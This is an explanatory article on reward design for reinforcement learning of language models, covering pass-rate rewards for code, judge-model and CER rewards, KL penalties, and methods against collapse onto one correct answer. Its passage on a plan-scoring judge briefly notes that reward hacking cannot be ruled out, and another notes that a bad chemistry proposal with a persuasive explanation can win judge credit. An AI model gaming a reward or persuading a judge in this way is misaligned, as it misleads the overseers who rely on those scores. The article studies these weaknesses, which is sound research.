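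This reward requires knowing the best possible answer, which takes an exact solver. Exact solvers are practical only for small problems, and the training routes had between four and nine stops. The 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the much larger QwQ-32B on these kinds of problems. But it had been trained on 9,000 of QwQ-32B's correct solutions before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

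### Counting the tests a program passes

The usual pass-or-fail reward for programming already accepts every valid alternative solution, unless the tests are flawed. A reward based on the share of tests passed does too, and it also gives partial credit to incomplete programs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards on three models. They mostly used GRPO but repeated the comparison on one model with RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The scores are for 403 held-out problems after 768 training steps.

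| Model and algorithm | pass@1, pass-or-fail | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, pass-or-fail | pass@16, share of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

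In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early learning, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. In the other three, pass@1 finished slightly or clearly lower with partial credit. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower in all four comparisons, so the models trained with partial credit solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts.

The two models in the first comparison also solved nearly the same training tasks. Of 3,521 tasks, both solved 2,650 at least once and neither solved 774, an agreement of 97%. The remaining 97 tasks split almost evenly between the two. Partial credit therefore didn't open up a new group of problems. (Two runs with the same reward might differ by as much, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.)

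They also tried partial credit for the first 256 steps and pass-or-fail rewards after that. The final scores were 40.6% for pass@1 and 57.8% for pass@16, almost the same as with pass-or-fail rewards throughout.

The rewards varied enough, since 47% of the programs in groups whose rollouts didn't all tie passed some but not all of the tests. The problem was that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. For example, one task gives a grid of numbers and asks for a new grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the entire grid together and divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it run out of time. Another program used a better method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The slow program gets the higher reward, even though the other one is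 nearer to a full solution.

To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed every test. They applied a small update from each group and measured how it changed the probability of a known correct program. The change was usually close to zero, because rollouts in the same group pushed the probability in opposite directions. A language model sorted the failed programs into those that needed small fixes and those that took a wrong approach. On 57% of the tasks, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only small fixes had a negative advantage.

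This diagnosis depends on a single reference answer for each task. The language model could label a program a wrong approach because its algorithm differed from the known solution's, and the update test measured progress only towards that solution. A program on its way to a different correct algorithm could therefore count as harmful. The pass@k results don't have this weakness, since any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

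Partial credit may work better in geometry than in programming because each constraint covers a separate part of the figure. The tests for a program usually run the same code on different inputs, so one small bug can make them all fail, and a method that will never work on large inputs can pass most of them.

### Judging meaning with a language model

Many answers, such as explanations and advice, can't be run or measured. A common solution is to ask a judge model whether an answer agrees with the reference and to use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward. This soft score reflects the judge's uncertainty, but within a GRPO group, trivial differences in the score can produce large advantages. If four correct answers score 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92, the last gets an advantage of −1.71. A yes-or-no judge would give all four the same reward, so training would not make any of them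 less likely.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, do without a separate judge. Their reward, CER, uses the policy's own probabilities to estimate how closely an answer is connected to the reference. The policy first writes several lines of reasoning for the question. For each one, the program computes the probability that the policy would finish with the answer a, and the probability that it would finish with the reference a*. The reward is

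CER(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ) P(a* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the j-th line of reasoning. In effect, CER asks how likely the reference would be after the kinds of reasoning that lead to a.

One of their examples is the question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation with two lines of reasoning.

| Final answer | Probability after reasoning 1 | Probability after reasoning 2 | CER |
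| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The paraphrase gets the same reward as the reference because both follow from the same reasoning. An exact match would give it 0.

CER works much less well when a correct answer differs from the reference. In the contest problem about two numbers that add up to 10, if the reference is "4 6", the answer "1 9" gets close to 0 because reasoning that finds 1 and 9 will almost never end with "4 6". Xiao and colleagues also prove that only the reference can earn the maximum reward of 1, and that the policy's average CER equals its probability of giving the reference exactly. CER is therefore a smoother version of exact match that still depends on one recorded answer.

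It can also reward a wrong answer that comes from nearly correct reasoning. For a question with the answer 14, the correct answer earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313, and 94 earned almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues describe this as credit for being numerically close, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, 13 earned partial credit because a small counting error turns 14 into 13.

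CER reuses the policy's 16 rollouts as its lines of reasoning, so it needs no extra sampling. It needs up to 272 extra probability calculations per question, or fewer if some answers are identical. After training on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, CER had the highest average score of the individual rewards tested, including exact match, hand-written rules and a trained verifier. But the tests for subjects other than mathematics were multiple choice, so they don't show how fairly CER treats differently worded answers.

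A rubric, like the one for medical answers described earlier, does not need a reference answer. Wu and colleagues use one to score the plan their model writes before each action. The judge checks whether the plan suits the task, fits what is on the screen, has steps of a sensible size and marks the right steps as done. One model trained only by imitation had ticked off "Select all text" without selecting anything, then clicked the same button for 15 steps. Under the rubric, such a plan should score below 0.5. Adding this score to the reward for accepted actions raised the OSWorld result from 11.84% to 13.24%.

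The judge recognized 94.5% of the plans that human annotators considered good. But about 19% of the plans it rated good were not good according to the annotators. Wu and colleagues call this an optimistic bias and say they can't rule out reward hacking. They also warn the judge may underrate valid but uncommon strategies.

Zhang and colleagues combine exact match with a judge. Reproducing the recorded reaction earns 1 point, and the correct format earns 0.2. The judge can add 0.6 if the proposed starting materials follow from the model's explanation, and 0.2 if the chemistry in the explanation is sound. A good proposal that isn't in the record can therefore earn 1 point out of 2, but so can a bad one with an explanation that convinces the judge. Even after this training, the model sometimes got basic chemistry wrong. In one case, it misread how two double bonds were connected and so suggested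 an unsuitable reaction.

### Choosing between the four approaches

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | Valid answers it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of accepted answers | People who can recognize a correct answer | Annotation, about 40 seconds per screen in the example above | Any answer that isn't on the list |
| Predicted effect | A model that predicts results accurately | Running that model on every rollout | Answers whose effects it predicts wrongly |
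| Measured success | Constraints, tests or an exact solver | Writing the checks and running every rollout | Answers that break a requirement the prompt didn't state |
| Judged meaning | A language model and either a reference or a rubric | Extra model calculations for every rollout | Different solutions, if it uses a reference, or unusual ones, if it uses a rubric |

Measuring whether an answer works is usually the best choice where possible, because nobody needs to have thought of the answer in advance. Listing the valid answers often takes less work when the alternatives are predictable. For the WordPress request, adding just one entry to the list would give the short call full marks.

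Designers can also start with a check that takes little compute and run a more demanding one only on what it rejects, as TinyV does with rejected mathematics answers. For screen actions, a judge could examine those that aren't on the list of accepted actions, and annotators could add the ones they confirm. If they added a keyboard shortcut, for example, the next model to try it would get full marks without another call to the judge.

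## Why one answer crowds out other accepted answers

Even when a verifier accepts every valid answer, a policy that repeats one correct answer gets as much reward as one that produces a variety of correct answers, so the reward does not encourage a model to keep producing all of them.

### A tie for the highest reward

Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem using a model with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The table gives each policy's expected reward (the total probability of its correct outputs) and its distance from the original model, using a measure explained below.

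| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Expected reward | Distance from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the first answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Equal split | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The last three policies tie for the highest possible reward. Sampling from the original model and discarding every wrong answer gives the filtered model, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

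A graded similarity reward does break the tie, but only in favour of the reference.

### What a penalty for drifting can preserve

GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model can also break the tie. With the penalty, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π‖a)

where π is the policy, a is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance in the table's last column:

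KL(π‖a) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / a(y))

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs the original model rarely gave. With β at 0.1, the filtered model scores 1 − 0.069 = 0.93, while the policy that always gives the first answer scores 0.77.

If the policy can take any form, the best one multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. As β shrinks, the probability of wrong answers approaches zero and the best policy approaches the filtered model.

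A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it writes one token at a time and would have to coordinate its choices across the whole output. In that case, training can only produce imperfect policies, and a small β favours accuracy over variety. Dymetman compares a policy that is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions with one that is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The second policy scores higher for any β below about 0.064.

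To show this in training, Dymetman used a deliberately limited model. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the output is correct if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. But the model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. To be right every time, it must pair each middle symbol with a single first symbol, so it can keep at most three of the nine correct sequences. With β at 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and with β at 0.1, 97% were 000.

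The model's limited view explains the fall from nine answers to three, but not the further fall from three to one. A policy that kept all three in their original proportions would be just as accurate and closer to the original model, so it would score higher. Training probably got stuck before reaching it. Dymetman found that even a model with a full view can collapse when β is small, and that starting from a policy trained with a larger β makes the collapse much less severe.

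One alternative is to swap the two distributions in the KL formula and measure the policy's distance from the filtered model. This heavily penalizes the policy for dropping any answer that the filtered model gives. But the limited model that does best on this measure is correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. This approach also requires sampling from the target distribution, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable. For the filtered model, researchers could sample the original model and discard its wrong answers, but this takes a lot of compute on hard prompts.

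Experiments show that the drawbacks of the ordinary penalty depend on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to compare the penalty with replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. The table shows the results with β at 0.3.

| Task | Diversity, penalty | Diversity, replay | pass@8, penalty | pass@8, replay |
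| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

The penalty preserved more variety on both tasks, but on MathIR it prevented most of the learning. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so it works best when that model is already capable, as *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also concludes.

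### How training picks a winner

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) attributes a model's narrowing towards fewer correct answers to sampling. A common correct answer appears in more rollouts than a rare one, so it gets more updates in its favour. Expected reward alone doesn't explain the narrowing, because a policy that gives varied correct answers ties for the highest expected reward.

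Suppose the five-output model produces 100 rollouts in its original proportions. Half are correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The second answer appears 22 times and the first 10 times. In a toy policy with one adjustable score per output, each correct rollout raises its output's score by 0.01 and each wrong one lowers it by 0.01. The second answer's probability then rises from 22% to 27.7%. The first answer's probability also rises, from 10% to 11.2%, but its share of the correct answers falls from 20% to 18.4%. Once few wrong answers remain, the second answer can become more likely only if the other correct ones become less likely.

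For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Lochab and colleagues give the expected change in one update as

Δ ln(π₁ / π₂) = η A⁺ K (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout and K is the number of rollouts. The more common answer pulls ahead, and it pulls ahead faster as the gap widens. Rad and colleagues' analysis also predicts that the model's initial favourite wins. If the answers start out equally likely, chance decides. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto whichever one happened to come up more often.

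The model's answers to a prompt narrow more slowly as its accuracy on that prompt rises, because A⁺ shrinks towards 0. One answer therefore has more opportunity to crowd out the others when a prompt stays difficult for a long time.

### What pass@k can reveal

Researchers often use pass@k to detect lost variety, but pass@k can also fall because a model gets worse at some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two hard problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 50% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 25%, while its average pass@64 has fallen from 96% to 53%. Pass@64 fell because the model now almost never solves the second problem, and this would happen even if it had only ever had one way to solve the first.

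GRPO has produced this pattern. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GRPO raised pass@1 in mathematics but lowered pass@k at large k. In a maze task where several routes may be valid, pass@k ended up barely higher than pass@1, so extra attempts hardly helped.

The paper's own method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. In seven of eight comparisons on mathematics problems, it had better pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. But MaxRL gives all correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, so it doesn't reward variety among them. A change in pass@k, such as the drop after training on the share of tests passed, is therefore only indirect evidence of how many different correct answers a model gives.

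### Giving rare answers more weight

Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, which shifts some of the advantage from common correct answers to rare ones. If a group has n correct rollouts, rollout i gets

A_i = A⁺ × [(1 − τ) + τ n v_i / Σ v_j]

where v_i is 1 divided by the policy's probability of writing that rollout, and τ sets how much advantage to redistribute. With one rollout of each correct answer from the five-output model and τ at 0.5, the three advantages change from +1 each to +1.25, +0.84 and +0.91. The total stays the same.

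UCPO aims for an equal split rather than the filtered model. Lochab and colleagues prove that an equal split is the safest choice if some correct answers might stop working. If any one of the three answers failed, the equal split would still succeed 67% of the time. The filtered model's success rate could fall to 56%, and a single-answer policy's could fall to 0%.

They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

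| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. The smallest model's pass@1 fell by 2 points, though the paper describes it as comparable. UCPO also raised the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions, from 0.182 to 0.215 on average. This is more direct evidence of variety than pass@k, but solutions with different equations can still follow the same method. UCPO's weights have a similar weakness, because a common method can count as rare if it is worded unusually.

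In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead count how many rollouts use each strategy. A larger language model sorts the rollouts for each problem by overall strategy, and the program divides each rollout's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of rollouts with that strategy and α is between 0 and 1. One of their examples is x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which a student can solve with the quadratic formula or by factoring. The table shows a hypothetical group of eight rollouts with α = 1.

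| Rollouts | GRPO advantage | Adjusted advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic formula, correct (three) | +1 | +0.33 |
| Factoring, correct (one) | +1 | +1 |
| Trial and error, wrong (three) | −1 | −0.33 |
| Graph, wrong (one) | −1 | −1 |

The two correct methods now get equal total weight. But the adjustment also penalizes a rare mistake more than a common one, even though the paper's diagram shows common wrong answers getting the lowest advantage. This could make the model less likely to retry a new method that fails the first time.

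On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@k for k up to 64 was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the adjustment. The gains over GRPO were much smaller in physics (0.228 to 0.236) and medicine (0.560 to 0.564).

Hu and colleagues also compared the model's correct solutions with human ones on 20 AIME problems. The adjusted model covered more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. In 32 attempts at one geometry problem, the adjusted model used all five known methods, while the original used two. Hu and colleagues didn't report these counts for the GRPO model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the adjustment.

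Giving rare answers extra weight also makes verifier errors more harmful. If a wrong answer passes the check and few other rollouts resemble it, both methods reinforce it more strongly than a common correct answer.

### Two opposite uses of similarity

Similarity can also measure how repetitive a group is. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, use a small model to turn each rollout into a list of numbers, compare the lists, and compute

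adjusted reward = r / (1 + Σ s)

where r is the original reward and the sum adds up the rollout's similarity to every other rollout in its group. Sim-RL and the patch reward in *SWE-RL* pay a model for resembling a recorded answer. This formula charges it for resembling its own other answers.

Similarity to a reference is used as a proxy for correctness, whereas DRA-GRPO uses similarity among sampled answers to adjust rewards and decides correctness with a separate check. With a pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer scores 0 however unusual it is. But if wrong answers earn partial credit, an unusual one can outscore a correct answer that repeats others.

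Penalizing repetition doesn't correct an original reward that undervalues an answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are the same long WordPress call, which includes the user agent, and the eighth is the short call. If the short call has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others, each long call gets an adjusted reward of 1 / (1 + 6 + 0.9) = 0.127. The short call's adjusted reward still depends on its original reward.

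| Original reward | Short call before adjustment | After adjustment | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | −2.65 |
| Sim-RL | 0.5 | 0.068 | −2.65 |
| Check that accepts both forms | 1 | 0.137 | +2.65 |

The adjustment favours the short call only if the verifier already gives it full reward. Ordinary GRPO would then give all eight calls an advantage of 0, whereas the adjusted version gives each long call −0.38 even though it is correct.

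Chen and colleagues tested the adjustment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six rollouts per prompt. Average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Nearly all of the GRPO gain comes from three more correct answers, two on a 30-problem test and one on a 40-problem test. Pass@1 also doesn't measure how varied the model's answers are.

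### Asking for several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one output instead of relying on repeated sampling for variety. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list, and a format rule requires the answers to be distinct, so repeating the safest one doesn't increase the reward.

They compared these lists with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. In the medical task, the model suggests possible diagnoses from a short description of a patient. In the question-answering task, each question has one correct answer, but some of the information needed to find it is missing.

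| Task | Correct answers per set, separate samples | Correct answers per set, list | First-answer accuracy, single-answer model | First-answer accuracy, list model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

(The paper labels the first measure a number of answers but defines it as a share. A number fits the results better.)

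Listing answers helped on all three tasks, but in diagnosis it made the first answer less accurate. In programming, it also used fewer than half as many tokens, because the model didn't have to restart its reasoning for each program.

The programs were less varied than the rise in distinct answers from 2.09 to 2.98 out of three suggests, because the count treats programs as different whenever their structure differs. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and the only difference is that one stores the text in variables first.

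A list reward still depends on what the verifier accepts. The medical task uses exact text matching against recorded diagnoses, so a reasonable diagnosis that wasn't recorded gets no reward.

*Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions with several correct options. The model must select all of them, so each question has only one fully correct output. The model may settle early on an incomplete selection, such as A when the answer is A, B and C.

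The EARS method measures how uncertain the model was while writing each rollout, and gives uncertain rollouts more weight when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. Its developers say this gives uncertain rollouts more influence on training, but the formula can do the opposite. Suppose an uncertain rollout earns 1 and a confident one earns −1. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. With the paper's initial settings, EARS gives +0.78 and −1.28, because the extra weight pulls the mean towards the uncertain rollout's reward. If the uncertain rollout is the wrong one, its penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.78. EARS may therefore help by penalizing uncertain failures less, even though it also rewards uncertain successes less.

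EARS also rewards reasoning similar to that of four stronger models, but only if the answer passes a correctness check. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly the right options.

| Method | MCTACO (questions about time) | MMLU-Multi (general knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 82.2% | 59.2% |
| With uncertainty weighting | 87.5% | 60.5% |
| Full EARS | 89.2% | 62.9% |

Removing the correctness condition lowered the MCTACO score from 89.2% to 84.6%, so rewarding resemblance to good reasoning helped more when wrong answers earned no credit for it. These results show that the model found complete selections more often, but not whether EARS would preserve several alternative solutions, because each question has only one solution.

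### When losing variety does no harm

Narrowing does little harm when the user needs only one answer and the alternatives are equally good. If a model always includes the optional user agent in the WordPress call, the user still finds out whether the site runs WordPress. Puri and colleagues consider the collapse onto one answer generally harmless on benchmarks that assume a single correct answer. In such cases, preserving variety may not justify a loss in performance, such as the 2-point drop in pass@1 with UCPO on the smallest model.

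Variety matters more when the user chooses among the answers, as when a doctor considers several diagnoses before ordering tests. It can also help when a program tries many answers and keeps one that works. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL needed up to about 20 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same result, but that figure depends on having a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer.
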